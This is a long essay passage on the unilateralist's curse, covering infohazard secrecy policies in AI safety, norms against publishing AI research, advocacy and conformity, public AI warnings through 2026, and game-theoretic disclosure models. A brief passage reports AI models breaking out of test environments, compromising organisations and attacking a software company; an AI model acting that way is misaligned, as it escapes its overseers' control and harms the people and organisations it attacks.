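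Conjecture expected its secrecy rules to be hard on its staff. Most were young immigrants who socialized mainly with colleagues, and they could not discuss secret projects even with many of those colleagues. An employee who heard an outsider describe an idea related to a secret project was allowed to listen but not to share related ideas in return, even if the two would never meet again. Conjecture called the resulting delay "a feature and not a bug".

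### What became of the policy

In the comments on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, a reader from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opposed consensus decisions in any organisation that needs to move fast. The reader proposed that one person be responsible for each decision, perhaps subject to a veto by some number of colleagues acting together. The reader also expected outside reviewers to take months over what should take days, and thought that at least two people should know every secret, so that Leahy would have someone to discuss the company's whole strategy with.

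Another reader noticed that the more people know a secret, the harder it becomes to relax the secrecy. In the model, a good result moves from secret to private about 60% of the time if two members and the coordinator must agree, but only 15% of the time if there are ten members. This is backwards, because a secret that ten people know is harder to keep.

By November 2022, the policy bound all employees. According to Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and the company knew of only one that had done so privately. Anthropic, a much larger AI company, had described weighing each release separately, with a formal infohazard review in difficult cases. A forum user who quoted this description remarked that the procedure did not seem very public.

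In June 2023 critics on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Conjecture's secrecy rules concentrated power in Leahy, because other employees might not know enough to judge whether the company was doing harm. Conjecture had also withheld details of its new research plan, citing infohazards, so outsiders found the plan hard to assess. The critics doubted the rules would survive commercial pressure, since Leahy or a majority of the owners could change them.

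Conjecture's original policy was still on its website in August 2026. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a shorter version that was online by September 2025, has the same requirements for making something public. The shorter version omits the names of possible outside reviewers but still refers to a list of "Trusted Sources" above. The original also promised better guidelines on choosing labels after a few months' trial, and the shorter version contains neither the promise nor the guidelines. Conjecture had planned to review the policy every quarter, but the shorter version looks more like a light edit than the result of repeated reviews. Neither version gives figures on how many projects became public or how often the outside reviewers disagreed, so readers can't tell from them whether the procedure suppressed good work.

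### Hazards on another person's model

Conjecture's rules apply to people who have signed an agreement. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, by Thane Ruthenis (December 2023), proposed a norm for everyone concerned about AI risk. An "exfohazard" is information that is safe for one person to know but dangerous if it becomes widely known. Ruthenis's main example is an insight into how to make AI more capable.

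Ruthenis's argument starts from the disagreement among alignment researchers, who hold very different theories of how AI might go wrong and tend to find each other's theories ridiculous. One theory is presumably closest to the truth, but nobody can be sure which. Suppose that each researcher feels free to repeat any secret that seems harmless on their own theory. Then either the dangerous secrets will leak, because most people hold the wrong theory and see no danger in them, or researchers will confide only in people who already agree with them. Ruthenis thinks both outcomes are very bad, and concludes that people should keep quiet about anything hazardous on another researcher's theory, even if they reject that theory.

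Taken literally, this is a consensus rule with no limit on who takes part. Anyone who thinks a piece of information is dangerous can stop everyone else from sharing it, so the most worried researcher decides. Ruthenis recognised this problem and gave the example of a stranger in the street announcing that nobody must ever mention birds. The proposal therefore lets people speak freely about anything they already knew, or later discover, without relying on another alignment researcher.

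With that clause, telling somebody a secret should not make them more likely to spread it. Ruthenis claims only that confiding becomes "mostly" safe. The listener might use the secret to speed up their own AI research. They might also drift towards work that leads them to the same idea, and then wrongly believe they found it independently.

A reader still called it a "terrible policy". Suppose Alice describes her research to someone, and Bob, who had nothing to do with the conversation, thinks it hazardous. The reader asked why Bob's opinion should silence the listener. Ruthenis replied that the summary had been ambiguous, and that only the person who passed on the secret has a say. Under the more exact version that came out of the discussion, if someone who thinks a fact is hazardous tells it to you, you must tell nobody until the time when you would otherwise have learned it.

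This is a much narrower veto. Alice can bind the people she tells, but Bob can't. The obligation ends when the listener would have found out anyway, or immediately if somebody who isn't worried would have told them the same thing. The difficulty is that nobody knows *t*. One reader suggested a similar rule, in which someone who would have found an idea in a week stays silent about it for a week, but was unsure whether people could safely rely on such estimates.

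Ruthenis didn't cite the unilateralist's curse, and the narrower rule doesn't depend on it. Another reader pointed out that the rule resembles an ordinary promise of confidentiality. Ruthenis answered that people treat a personal secret as belonging to its owner, but may treat a hazard as a question of fact, and so feel entitled to ignore the warning once they decide the hazard isn't real. That seems a good reason to state the promise explicitly.

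The rule hinders public argument. Ruthenis's own example of what a listener should not do is write a post refuting the supposed hazard. If Alice is wrong, people who learned of the idea only from her can tell her so in private, but they can't let others check who is right. Alice's judgement stands until she changes her mind or the listener would have found the idea without her.

### An appeal to stop publishing

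Ruthenis would let researchers discuss what they already know. A few months later, in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Tamsin Leake (2024) asked them to stop sharing new work publicly, even if it was entirely their own. Leake argued that almost any idea about AI might be hazardous, because the people trying to build powerful AI far outnumber those trying to make it safe and have far more money. A discovery that helps both groups equally could therefore leave the world worse off. Leake said researchers should share ideas only in private with people they trust, and suggested that they keep the ideas to themselves because nobody had built a good system for sharing them that way.

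Leake also rejected the excuse that an idea is "already out there". Drawing attention to a published idea may lead more people to use it, and the same worry led Conjecture to hide its interest in known techniques. The simple model of the curse leaves out this effect, as it does with the later synthesis of vaccinia.

In the post, Leake advised researchers to ask whether publication would help alignment more than capabilities, and to expect the answer to be no. Leake didn't invoke the curse or ask for a group decision. This approach gives less weight to other people's judgement than the principle of conformity does, although the result is usually the same silence.

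One critic replied with a rough calculation. If at least ten times as many people work on making AI more capable as on making it safe, and both groups are equally good at research, then moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed progress there by no more than about 10%. If secrecy halved the pace of safety research, the loss would be far larger than any plausible gain. Another reader objected that one safety technique had helped capabilities far more than the effort behind it would suggest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, had turned OpenAI's text predictors into a widely useful product. The critic doubted that example, but the dispute depends on whether such cases exist, because the number of researchers is a poor measure of their effect on capabilities if a few results matter much more than the rest.

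Others doubted that isolated ideas were so dangerous. They argued that most ideas fail and that AI companies lack evidence about which ones work. Secrecy might even lead researchers to overrate their own ideas, because they would never test them or hear criticism. In the comments, Leake asked for much less than the title implies, explaining that the post was meant to make people weigh whether to publish and that researchers should still do whatever they expect to have the best results.

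### From secrets to public warnings

Aaron Scher applied the curse to advocacy in an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a simpler guide to the 2016 paper with examples for people who work in AI safety or try to expand the movement. One example is "Yelling 'AI is going to kill us all' from the mountain tops." Scher observed that almost anybody could do this, and that effective altruists were not doing it at the time because it would make them look strange and might not help to solve alignment. He didn't rule it out permanently, but he told readers that everyone else had also thought of the idea and had largely decided against it.

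Scher advised a would-be campaigner to find out why others were holding back, to act with their agreement, and to arrange a majority vote in advance if possible. Failing that, deferring to what the group was already doing was often safer. He did not give every member a veto, and warned that one objector can spoil a good plan. He also accepted that groups often already lean against independent action.

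Scher's reading of the silence is questionable, because silence is evidence against a public warning only if many people considered giving one and independently judged that it would do harm. His own advice lists other explanations, such as people not having thought about it much or believing that their talents lie elsewhere. Those who did consider it belonged to one movement and shared a fear of looking odd, so a hundred silent members might represent only a few separate judgements. A commenter added that most people hesitate to act even when it would do a little good, in which case the first person to speak may simply be braver than the rest.

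*Digital minds* are AI systems that might have experiences or interests and so deserve moral consideration. In 2025 the essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* extended the argument to campaigning on their behalf, citing the 2016 paper and Scher's explainer. It gives the example of ten organisations that share a goal and each judge difficult questions correctly 90% of the time. They must decide whether to make digital minds a national political issue now or wait until the science is better. In the example, waiting is the better choice, and nine organisations see this, but the tenth misjudges the question and goes ahead.

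If their errors are independent, the chance that none of the ten goes ahead is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The essay then supposes that each organisation looks hard for flaws in its own reasoning, cutting its error rate to 7%, and asks the others to do the same, cutting it to 3%. The chance that nobody acts wrongly rises to about 48% with internal checks alone and about 74% with both. These reductions are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured how much such checking helps campaigners.

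Checking makes an organisation less likely to start a bad campaign and, unlike a veto, also less likely to reject a good one. In this example, it still leaves a 26% chance of a mistake. A majority vote would do much better. Even without checking, the chance that at least half of the ten organisations are wrong at once is under 0.2%, provided that their errors are independent and the outvoted organisations accept the result.

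The essay recommends voting and bargaining, among other remedies. For example, if one group wants a protest movement and another wants to lobby Congress, and each thinks the other's plan would ruin its own, both might settle for quieter work with officials. An organisation that can't consult anyone should raise its standard for acting and consider the case in which its own choice determines the outcome. No one's agreement is strictly necessary, so if a disagreement remains, the group votes if it has agreed to do so, and otherwise the organisation that wants to act decides for itself.

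This reasoning is more useful to campaigns when they can choose when to act than when they can only speak or stay silent. An organisation that is ready to start years before any of its allies has some reason to think it is too early, and can respond by waiting a little longer. The essay also allows unilateral action where the harm would be small and easy to reverse, or where the person who acts bears the downsides and everyone shares the benefits.

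A public warning usually fits those exceptions better than a leaked pathogen design, which nobody can take back. One warning about AI seldom settles anything, because other people can dispute it, the speaker can withdraw it, and a better campaign can follow. Its effect also depends heavily on who gives it and how well, so a shy researcher's silence is little evidence of what would happen if a skilled speaker gave the warning.

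Campaigns can still do lasting harm. A clumsy one might turn a political party against the whole subject or make officials stop returning calls, and this kind of backlash is the main concern in the digital minds essay. But campaigners can discuss that risk openly with anyone, including opponents, because describing a proposed campaign does not reveal dangerous information. That makes it easier to insist on consultation before a campaign than before disclosing an infohazard, and harder to justify letting one worried colleague forbid the campaign.

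## The charge that the argument protects conformity and silences dissent

Asking would-be campaigners to wait for their colleagues' agreement discourages them from voicing opinions as well as from revealing secrets. Critics object that publicly disagreeing with one's own group is already hard, and that giving people a respectable reason to stay silent mostly helps those who benefit from their silence. Their arguments concern both the model's assumptions and how people use it.

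### Whether people already hold back too much

According to the LessWrong essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a general principle of conformity would be "just one more source of drag on progress". People already tend to go along with those around them, as the psychologist Solomon Asch found, and feel loyal to their friends and tribe. Dissenters also risk punishment, such as prison or execution in some places and a lawsuit or a lost grant in others.

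The essay allows for caution in a few areas, such as weapons technology, but argues that the dangers there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are "at most a minor factor". The horsepox dispute counts against this, since experts disagreed about the danger and the project's backers hoped for a safer vaccine.

Several readers replied that history may be a poor guide. One thought that acting alone could be good "until it suddenly isn't", and that technology has entered a fundamentally different phase. Another objected that people in every age could have said the same, and mentioned bronze and gunpowder. A further reply argued that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, someone else would have invented it slightly later, so his choice affected only the timing, whereas some future invention might decide whether humanity survives.

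This reply is harder to apply to disclosure than it looks. The curse is strongest where many people could release the same information, and in those cases one person's silence is also most likely to do no more than delay the release. Withholding GPT-2, for example, achieved a delay of a few months.

Another reader thought the printing press had never given individuals much power, because a text has no effect unless an audience takes it up. That is true of a manifesto, but a recipe for a virus needs only one competent reader. The pressures listed in the essay also discourage some disclosures more than others. An employee who wants to criticise her employer faces most of them, while a virologist with a striking result faces few and has a career reason to publish. The same person could be too hesitant to criticise and too willing to publish, and a general instruction to act alone less often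 would make the hesitation worse.

### Colleagues who benefit from silence

The essay's examples of people who did good by acting alone include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved Americans to freedom. Neither shared a goal with the people they defied, so the model doesn't apply to them. It better fits another of the essay's examples, Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in nineteenth-century Vienna who wanted his colleagues to wash their hands before delivering babies. Those colleagues presumably shared his goal of keeping the mothers alive.

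One commenter on the essay pointed out that the model predicts too many releases only if everyone decides on the basis of the common good. People may instead stay silent because their values differ or because of incentives they don't notice. The commenter observed that most of those who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had been involved in the conduct the papers revealed.

The earlier example of scientists with a secret shows how much this matters. If the true value is either −1 or +1, an honest colleague's silence counts as much as a vote. It shifts the odds towards harm by a factor of 5.3, and four independent silences shift them by about 790. If there is an even chance that each colleague would have stayed silent whatever they thought, one silence shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.6, and four shift them by about 6. A scientist who suspects her colleagues' motives should still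 give their silence some weight, but it takes much less opposing evidence to outweigh it.

The same commenter replied on behalf of effective altruists that most of them joined the movement because they already had similar ideas about the common good. Cooperation also benefits members, so they feel some pressure to assume that others act in good faith. The model therefore fits the movement better than it fits a government at war.

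But people who share an ultimate goal can have different stakes in a particular disclosure. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which could lose value if a warning frightened the public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of AI, two months before his shares there would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Outsiders can't tell whether a colleague who stays and says nothing believes that a public warning would do harm or is waiting for shares to vest.

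Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, has taken this suspicion further. She went through 33 types of information hazard described by Bostrom and found conflicting interests, or something close to them, in 21. She concluded that when people often need the concept of an information hazard, their interests probably differ. This doesn't refute the model, because the conflict is often between the people who know a secret and a stranger who might misuse it, as when five scientists with the same goals all fear the same terrorist. Her argument is stronger when leaders withhold information from their followers and say it is for the followers' good, because the followers then lack what they would need to check that claim.

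### When a large majority counts as one opinion

Even people with the same goal and no stake in silence may not have formed their opinions independently. Another commenter on the essay imagined a population in which 90% follow one religion and take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. Anything the guru opposes then looks unilateral, even if the other 10% follow many different religions and gurus and all think he is wrong.

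For example, in a group of a hundred people, the guru's ninety followers contribute one independent judgement between them and the ten dissenters contribute ten. If each independent judgement is right 60% of the time, the odds are about 38 to 1 that the dissenters are right, although they would lose a vote by ninety to ten.

Real groups seldom have a single guru, but partly shared errors have a similar effect. If half the variance in each person's error comes from a common source, the average of a hundred people's estimates is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones, and adding more people can't improve on that. Someone who counts a hundred silent colleagues as a hundred independent pieces of evidence therefore overestimates the evidence about fiftyfold.

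Pressure to conform creates shared errors where none existed. Five scientists who judge independently and vote will wrongly approve a harmful discovery (V* = −1) 3.1% of the time. If the others respect one of them so much that each copies her view half the time, the majority is wrong 12.8% of the time, not much better than her 15.9% alone. Conformity also makes the group's agreement look stronger, even when the group is wrong. All five approve the harmful discovery 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.01% when they judge independently.

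The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* contrasts the curse with the work of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who blames conformity for some of the worst decisions groups make and favours policies to prevent groupthink. The two positions are compatible if people conform in their actions but not their beliefs.

Agreement is worth much more when it comes from people who usually disagree. The commenter with the guru cited a technique of the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who becomes more confident than any of his forecasters when they reach the same conclusion from different directions. For example, if a claim starts at even odds and five people each have independent evidence that alone would make it 70% likely, their combined evidence makes it almost 99% likely. If their only evidence is the same report, the claim remains 70% likely.

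A group can use this technique only if its members seriously consider that the group may be wrong. The commenter was frustrated that people worried about the curse tend to discourage this, and proposed the slogan "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," meaning that people should build their own picture of the world but rely on many people's pictures when choosing an important action. This resembles Bostrom and colleagues' advice to comply in action and defy in thought, but adds a reason for the defiance, which is that it improves the judgement everyone then complies with.

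Thought is easy to separate from action when the action is cooling the planet, because people can debate that for years without doing it. The separation is harder with a dangerous discovery, because nobody can argue publicly that it is safe without revealing something about it. The scientists who already know about it can still judge independently, for instance by each writing down an estimate before anyone speaks. A duty to act together gives no reason to suppress opinions that contain no dangerous information, such as criticism of a funder, a plan or a public agency, because such criticism is part of how a group thinks.

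Groups may not keep to this distinction. One LessWrong writer who wanted people to take the curse seriously thought the main problem with trying to lift it was that "it's very easy to enforce dangerous conformity". A group can punish a dissenter what may be years before it finds out whether the dissenter was right.

### The curse as a substitute for reasons

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* ends with a request that people who favour inaction argue from specific harms instead of a general rule. People can appeal to the curse without identifying any harm, simply by pointing out that others could have acted and did not, so they can use it as easily against disclosing an embarrassing memo as against disclosing a pathogen design. This is why Davis suspected that some people who cited the curse were protecting a group's power.

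The best defence is that objectors sometimes can't give their specific reason for objecting without pointing readers to the danger. In those cases, the silence of others who understood the paper is useful evidence. This defence doesn't cover someone who objects to a critical essay, since that person can normally say what is false or harmful in it. If an objector could give a specific reason but cites only the curse, readers have grounds for suspicion.

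A longstanding member of the effective altruism community has accused its leaders of applying the idea selectively. He wrote that ordinary members who want to try something risky must beware of the curse and build consensus, while the movement's largest funder, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million on its own judgement.

A reader denied that this was hypocrisy. He compared a thousand people who each have a button that would eliminate all mosquitoes with one person who has the only such button. Each of the thousand should wonder why nobody else has pressed theirs, but the person with the only button has no one else's restraint to learn from. The reader thought the curse didn't apply to the grant, since perhaps no other billionaire was approaching philanthropy in this way at the time. He thought it would apply to an inflammatory campaign about AI, which many people could have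 started and nobody had.

He is right about the mathematics, since the best threshold for acting is zero when only one person can act and rises as more people can. But under the model, an ordinary member with a common opportunity should show more restraint than a rich donor with a unique one, even if the donor's judgement is no better and the donor's mistakes do more damage. The argument therefore restrains people with little power most, even if nobody misuses it. Donors have a separate reason to consult others, because a majority of independent judges makes fewer mistakes than one person.

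### Accounts from inside the movement

There is little direct evidence that people have used the curse to suppress criticism. In the best-documented case, the LessWrong reader who cited it against the post about the CDC also gave a specific reason, and the post stayed up. The complaint about Open Philanthropy describes a general pattern but gives no example of someone the argument silenced.

A dispute over a protest comes close to an example of this. Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI, had to correct the description of a protest about OpenAI and military work. A critic thought she should have done more. By her account, he called for "mechanisms" across the effective altruism community to prevent "unilateral action", and his criticism read as an accusation of lying or manipulation. The complaint about accuracy is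 specific and reasonable. It is less obvious why an inaccurate description would require community control over who may protest, because an accurately described protest that nobody else approved of would be just as unilateral.

Better-known accounts describe pressure or secrecy and don't mention the curse. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing methods of studying threats to humanity's survival were "not yet fit for purpose" and might increase harm. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer called it the most emotionally draining paper the two had ever written. It had 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over whether to publish it.

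Some people who read drafts tried to stop publication. Cremer attributed this largely to a fear of offending important funders. Senior scholars told Cremer and her co-author privately that criticizing the movement's central figures could lose them their funding. Cremer did not know whether this fear was justified. William MacAskill replied that he was sorry about what the two had gone through and offered to help find money for other critical work.

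His reply suggests that the scholars may have feared a punishment that at least some leaders did not want to impose. Their fear could have stopped the paper anyway, because people who expect retaliation will discourage criticism even if no funder asks them to. Afterwards, many people privately thanked Cremer and Kemp for a paper they wouldn't have dared to write. Some said they had independently reached the same conclusions but didn't want to be publicly associated with them. It would have been a mistake to read these people's public silence as disagreement.

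Among other reforms, Cremer wanted the movement to "stop classifying everything as info hazards". She gave no example of anyone using that label against the paper.

Secrecy about research is the main subject of Taylor's account, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, which covers the years around 2017. MIRI's researchers were not supposed to ask one another about their projects, but they could describe them to an executive, who would connect people doing similar work. Taylor recalls people telling her that she was endangering the world just by discussing AI openly in the abstract. She also doubted that very powerful AI would arrive soon, and someone in the community told her that to hold this view she must think she was a better reasoner than Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. This is an appeal to a guru in almost the same sense as the earlier example, although Taylor adds that Yudkowsky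 would reject such reasoning.

She also describes a problem that applies to any secrecy rule. The rule covered so much that it was hard to discuss the rule itself, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether it was sensible. People in charge also discouraged her from revealing things that would hurt the organisation's "brand", which is a different motive from preventing harm to the world.

There is some reason to keep quiet about when AI will arrive, because even if a forecast may be harmless, the reasons for it can point to the technologies that matter most. One LessWrong user compared discussing the question to discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible before anyone had built one. But Taylor later published forecasting work much like the post that people had discouraged, and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was.

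People Taylor criticised disputed much of her story. In the comments collected under *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, wrote that many of her claims seemed to him "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Others complained that she presented her inferences about people's motives as facts. Taylor accepted one factual correction and acknowledged that wanting to protect a friend had probably made her write more like a lawyer. Most of the argument was about the causes of a mental health crisis she had described. Much less of it was about the secrecy rules, so that part of her account was neither confirmed nor refuted.

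The votes on her first post show how quickly people's opinions can come to depend on one another. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor reports that the post scored above 200 until Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the community's most popular writers, criticised it in a comment. Its score fell to 61, while his comment reached 382. He claimed to supply important information that she had left out, so readers had a legitimate reason to change their minds. But because these hundreds of votes followed one man's comment, they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

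### Public warnings since 2023

The advice against acting alone has probably affected more people considering campaigns or public statements than people considering whether to reveal secrets. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a movement that has historically played an "inside game", working mostly behind the scenes. Scher's example of something to avoid, shouting that AI will kill everyone, dates from that period. Many people have since given roughly that warning, so the advice can now be compared with what happened.

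*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between the LessWrong users Orpheus and hath, describes an early case. Orpheus recalls wanting to meet privately with congressional offices in the spring of 2023, while working at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people in the field. Most thought the idea was important but confusing, several encouraged it, and one fairly prominent person explicitly said not to do it.

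That objection would have ended the plan under a consensus rule, and a vote would have been hard to interpret because most people had no firm opinion. With the employer's approval, Orpheus held a few meetings, thought they were going well, and went on to hold 50 to 70. The staffers were more open to talking about extinction than Orpheus had expected, and about four of them cared a great deal and could help with legislation.

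Orpheus admits that the meetings may have gone less well than they seemed, since staffers have to be polite, and that clumsy newcomers can damage existing work. Still, Orpheus found the field's culture "overly protectionistic" and thought it had slowed new policy efforts considerably. Starting with a few meetings and stopping if they went badly was a sensible alternative to waiting for agreement, but someone deciding whether to publish a pathogen's genome doesn't have that option.

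More prominent warnings followed that spring. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and later that month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers, comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Orpheus, who helped draft the statement, expected little from it but later considered it more than a hundred times as useful as many other projects. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* credits people worried about AI with helping to shape the Biden administration's policy and organising prominent calls for international limits.

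The essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. It blames this partly on organisations that censor themselves and on funders who treat repeated warnings as redundant. By its count, American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. These are one campaigner's estimates, but they suggest that repeating a warning may be useful even if publishing a secret a second time adds little, because the same official may have to hear the warning many times before it has any effect.

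Coxon's resignation is the most prominent case so far. In early September 2026 he wrote on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reports that the post passed 100 million views within days. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million, and a warning from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had reached about 1 million in two days.

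Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. This second post drew 41 million views. Hubinger had been giving such warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*), and his audience had changed far more than his message. In the meantime, Anthropic had become extremely valuable, its models had broken out of test environments and compromised at least three organisations, and OpenAI's models had attacked the software company Hugging Face. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground that had since dried out.

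The American backlash against AI had centred on jobs, deepfakes and power bills, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but by the next afternoon alarm about extinction had spread to politicians in both parties. It is hard to tell how much of this Coxon caused. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention surged after his post, but that calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies added to it. Headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* show that Anthropic had proposed a collective slowdown in June, and that candidates who backed AI regulation did well in the November midterm elections. The attack on Hugging Face would have worried Congress even if no one had resigned.

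Attention also didn't stop the companies. In November more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement about the dangers of Anthropic's work. The day after it appeared, Anthropic sold shares to the public and raised more than $81 billion, the largest such sale on record (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). The number of people who read Coxon's warning therefore doesn't settle whether it did good on balance.

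Some of the harm that cautious people feared may also have occurred, and withdrawing a warning would not undo it. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an account in the suspect's name had posted about a recent book arguing that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. It also reports that industry figures, including an OpenAI executive, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". OpenAI has an interest in that explanation. But *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in Transformer, which is not an industry publication, also suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of how the movement raised the alarm. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group, and PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation.

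It remains unclear whether people were right to hold back before 2023. The reach of Coxon's post is weak evidence that a similar campaign would have succeeded in 2022, because the incidents that made people receptive had not yet happened, and Leike's post spread much less even in 2024. On the other hand, one of the main reasons for restraint was the fear that early warnings would discredit the subject so badly that nobody would listen later, and the warnings of 2023 and 2024 did not stop people from listening in 2026. Hinton and the signatories of the 2023 statement were unusually credible, though, and less respected people might have done more damage. The early warnings may also have helped prepare the public for the later one, in which case they were more valuable than their small audiences suggest.

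The comparison does show a weakness in treating other people's silence as advice. The value of a warning changed between 2022 and 2026, unlike in the model, where the value of an act is fixed. Scher did not rule out a loud campaign permanently, but a person who stays quiet because everyone else is quiet can't tell when the reasons for silence no longer apply, and adds to the silence that others treat as advice. Coxon doesn't seem to have solved this problem by judging the moment well, since in Lambert's account he had no idea what his post would lead to.

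## Whether people act as the model assumes: game theory and experiments

The model of the curse assumes that everyone is a naive actor, who speaks whenever they think it worthwhile. Other people's silence is evidence against speaking only if they would have spoken had they thought it worthwhile. Naive actors need a norm to restrain them, but people who already allow for what others' silence implies would be correcting for the same problem twice if they also followed such a norm. Game theory can show what fully rational people would do, and a few experiments show how close real people come to that.

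### Why rational people don't simply follow their own judgement

The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* criticizes informal discussions for presenting the curse as a problem for any group of altruists without mentioning that the altruists in the model are irrational. It accepts the mathematics of Bostrom and colleagues and examines what would happen if the same people reasoned better.

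Its version of the airborne HIV case is simpler than the bell-curve model. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each scientist privately forms a favourable or unfavourable impression of it, which has a fixed chance of being right, say 75%, independently of the others' impressions. They decide simultaneously, without talking, and the discovery is released if any one of them publishes. They all want the group to choose correctly and regard wrongful publication and wrongful silence as equally bad.

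Suppose there are 15 scientists, each of whom plans to publish if her impression is favourable, and each impression shifts the odds by a factor of 3. If one of them has a favourable impression, her choice matters only if the other 14 all stay silent, which under this plan means that all 14 have unfavourable impressions. In that case, one of their impressions cancels hers, and the remaining 13 leave odds of 3^13 to 1, or about 1.6 million to 1, that publication would do harm. She should therefore keep quiet, even though nobody has told her what they think.

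In general, with n people whose impressions are right with probability p, the chance that publication is good in the decisive case is

1 / [1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2)]

This is below one half with three or more people, so everyone following their own impression is not an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own plan.

Universal silence isn't an equilibrium either. If everyone stayed silent whatever they thought, their silence would carry no information, because colleagues with favourable impressions would be silent too. A scientist with a favourable impression would be back to a 75% chance that publication is good, so she should publish.

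Both conclusions can change if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If wrongful publication is at least three times as bad as wrongful silence, a 75% chance of doing good is not enough to justify publishing, and universal silence becomes an equilibrium. Now suppose that wrongful silence is twice as bad as wrongful publication, so that any chance of doing good above one in three justifies publishing. Suppose also that three people have impressions that are 60% accurate. If two of them follow their impressions and stay silent, publication has a 40% chance of being good if the third person's impression is favourable and a 23% chance if it is unfavourable. The third person should therefore publish only if their impression is favourable, so following one's own impression is an equilibrium. In the post's example, any chance above 10% justifies publishing, so even a person with an unfavourable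 impression should publish.

### Publishing 15% of the time

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the scientists can reach an equilibrium by randomising. Each stays silent if her impression is unfavourable and publishes with some probability x if it is favourable. A colleague then stays silent with probability 1 − px if publication is good and 1 − (1 − p)x if it is bad. A scientist is willing to leave her choice to chance only if publishing and silence look equally good to her in the decisive case, which requires

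p(1 − px)^(n − 1) = (1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)x]^(n − 1)

For 15 people with 75% accurate impressions, x is about 15%. At that rate, the silence of 14 colleagues shifts the odds towards harm by a factor of exactly 3, which cancels one favourable impression. Bostrom and colleagues' five-person example with green and red lights comes from the same calculation.

| How 15 people decide | Chance of publishing a harmful discovery | Chance of suppressing a good one |
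|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own impression | 98.7% | about 1 in a billion |
| Each publishes on 15% of favourable impressions | 42.6% | 17.7% |
| One of them decides for everyone | 25% | 25% |
| They hold a majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rational reasoning more than halves the chance of wrongful publication, but the chance remains large. When a discovery is harmful, nearly four of the 15 people will on average have a mistaken favourable impression, and any one of them can publish it. Each person publishes less often in larger groups, about 2% of the time in a group of a hundred, but the group's chance of wrongful publication tends towards 42% and its chance of wrongful silence towards 19%. The post concludes that Bostrom and colleagues may have been too optimistic in writing that rational people lift the curse.

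These 15 rational people make a mistake 30% of the time on average, compared with 25% for one person deciding alone. They would do better to let one of them decide, which is in effect the rule about the tallest person. That arrangement is also an equilibrium. If the chosen person stays silent, her unfavourable impression exactly cancels a colleague's favourable one, so the colleague has no reason to disclose.

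People randomise partly because all favourable impressions are equally strong in the post's simple set-up. Real evidence varies in strength, so a scientist can choose to publish only when hers is unusually strong. Suppose that the true value is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and that 15 people have the independent, standard normal errors of the earlier examples. If each applies the best threshold, about 1.76, they publish a harmful discovery 4.3% of the time and suppress a good one 2.2% of the time. One person deciding alone makes each of these errors 15.9% of the time. Rational caution can therefore work well when people can tell strong evidence from weak, but a majority vote does far better, with an error rate of about 0.1%.

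With the simple impressions, the result also changes quickly as wrongful publication becomes worse. If it is twice as bad as wrongful silence, a very large group publishes a harmful discovery only 18% of the time but suppresses a good one 54% of the time. If it is three times as bad, nobody ever publishes. Even if all 15 scientists had favourable impressions, which together would put the odds that publication was good at about 14 million to 1, they would all keep quiet because none could see the others' impressions. Rational people who decide alone may therefore disclose too little dangerous information. They have as much reason to consult one another as naive actors do, but consultation would mostly lead them to release more.

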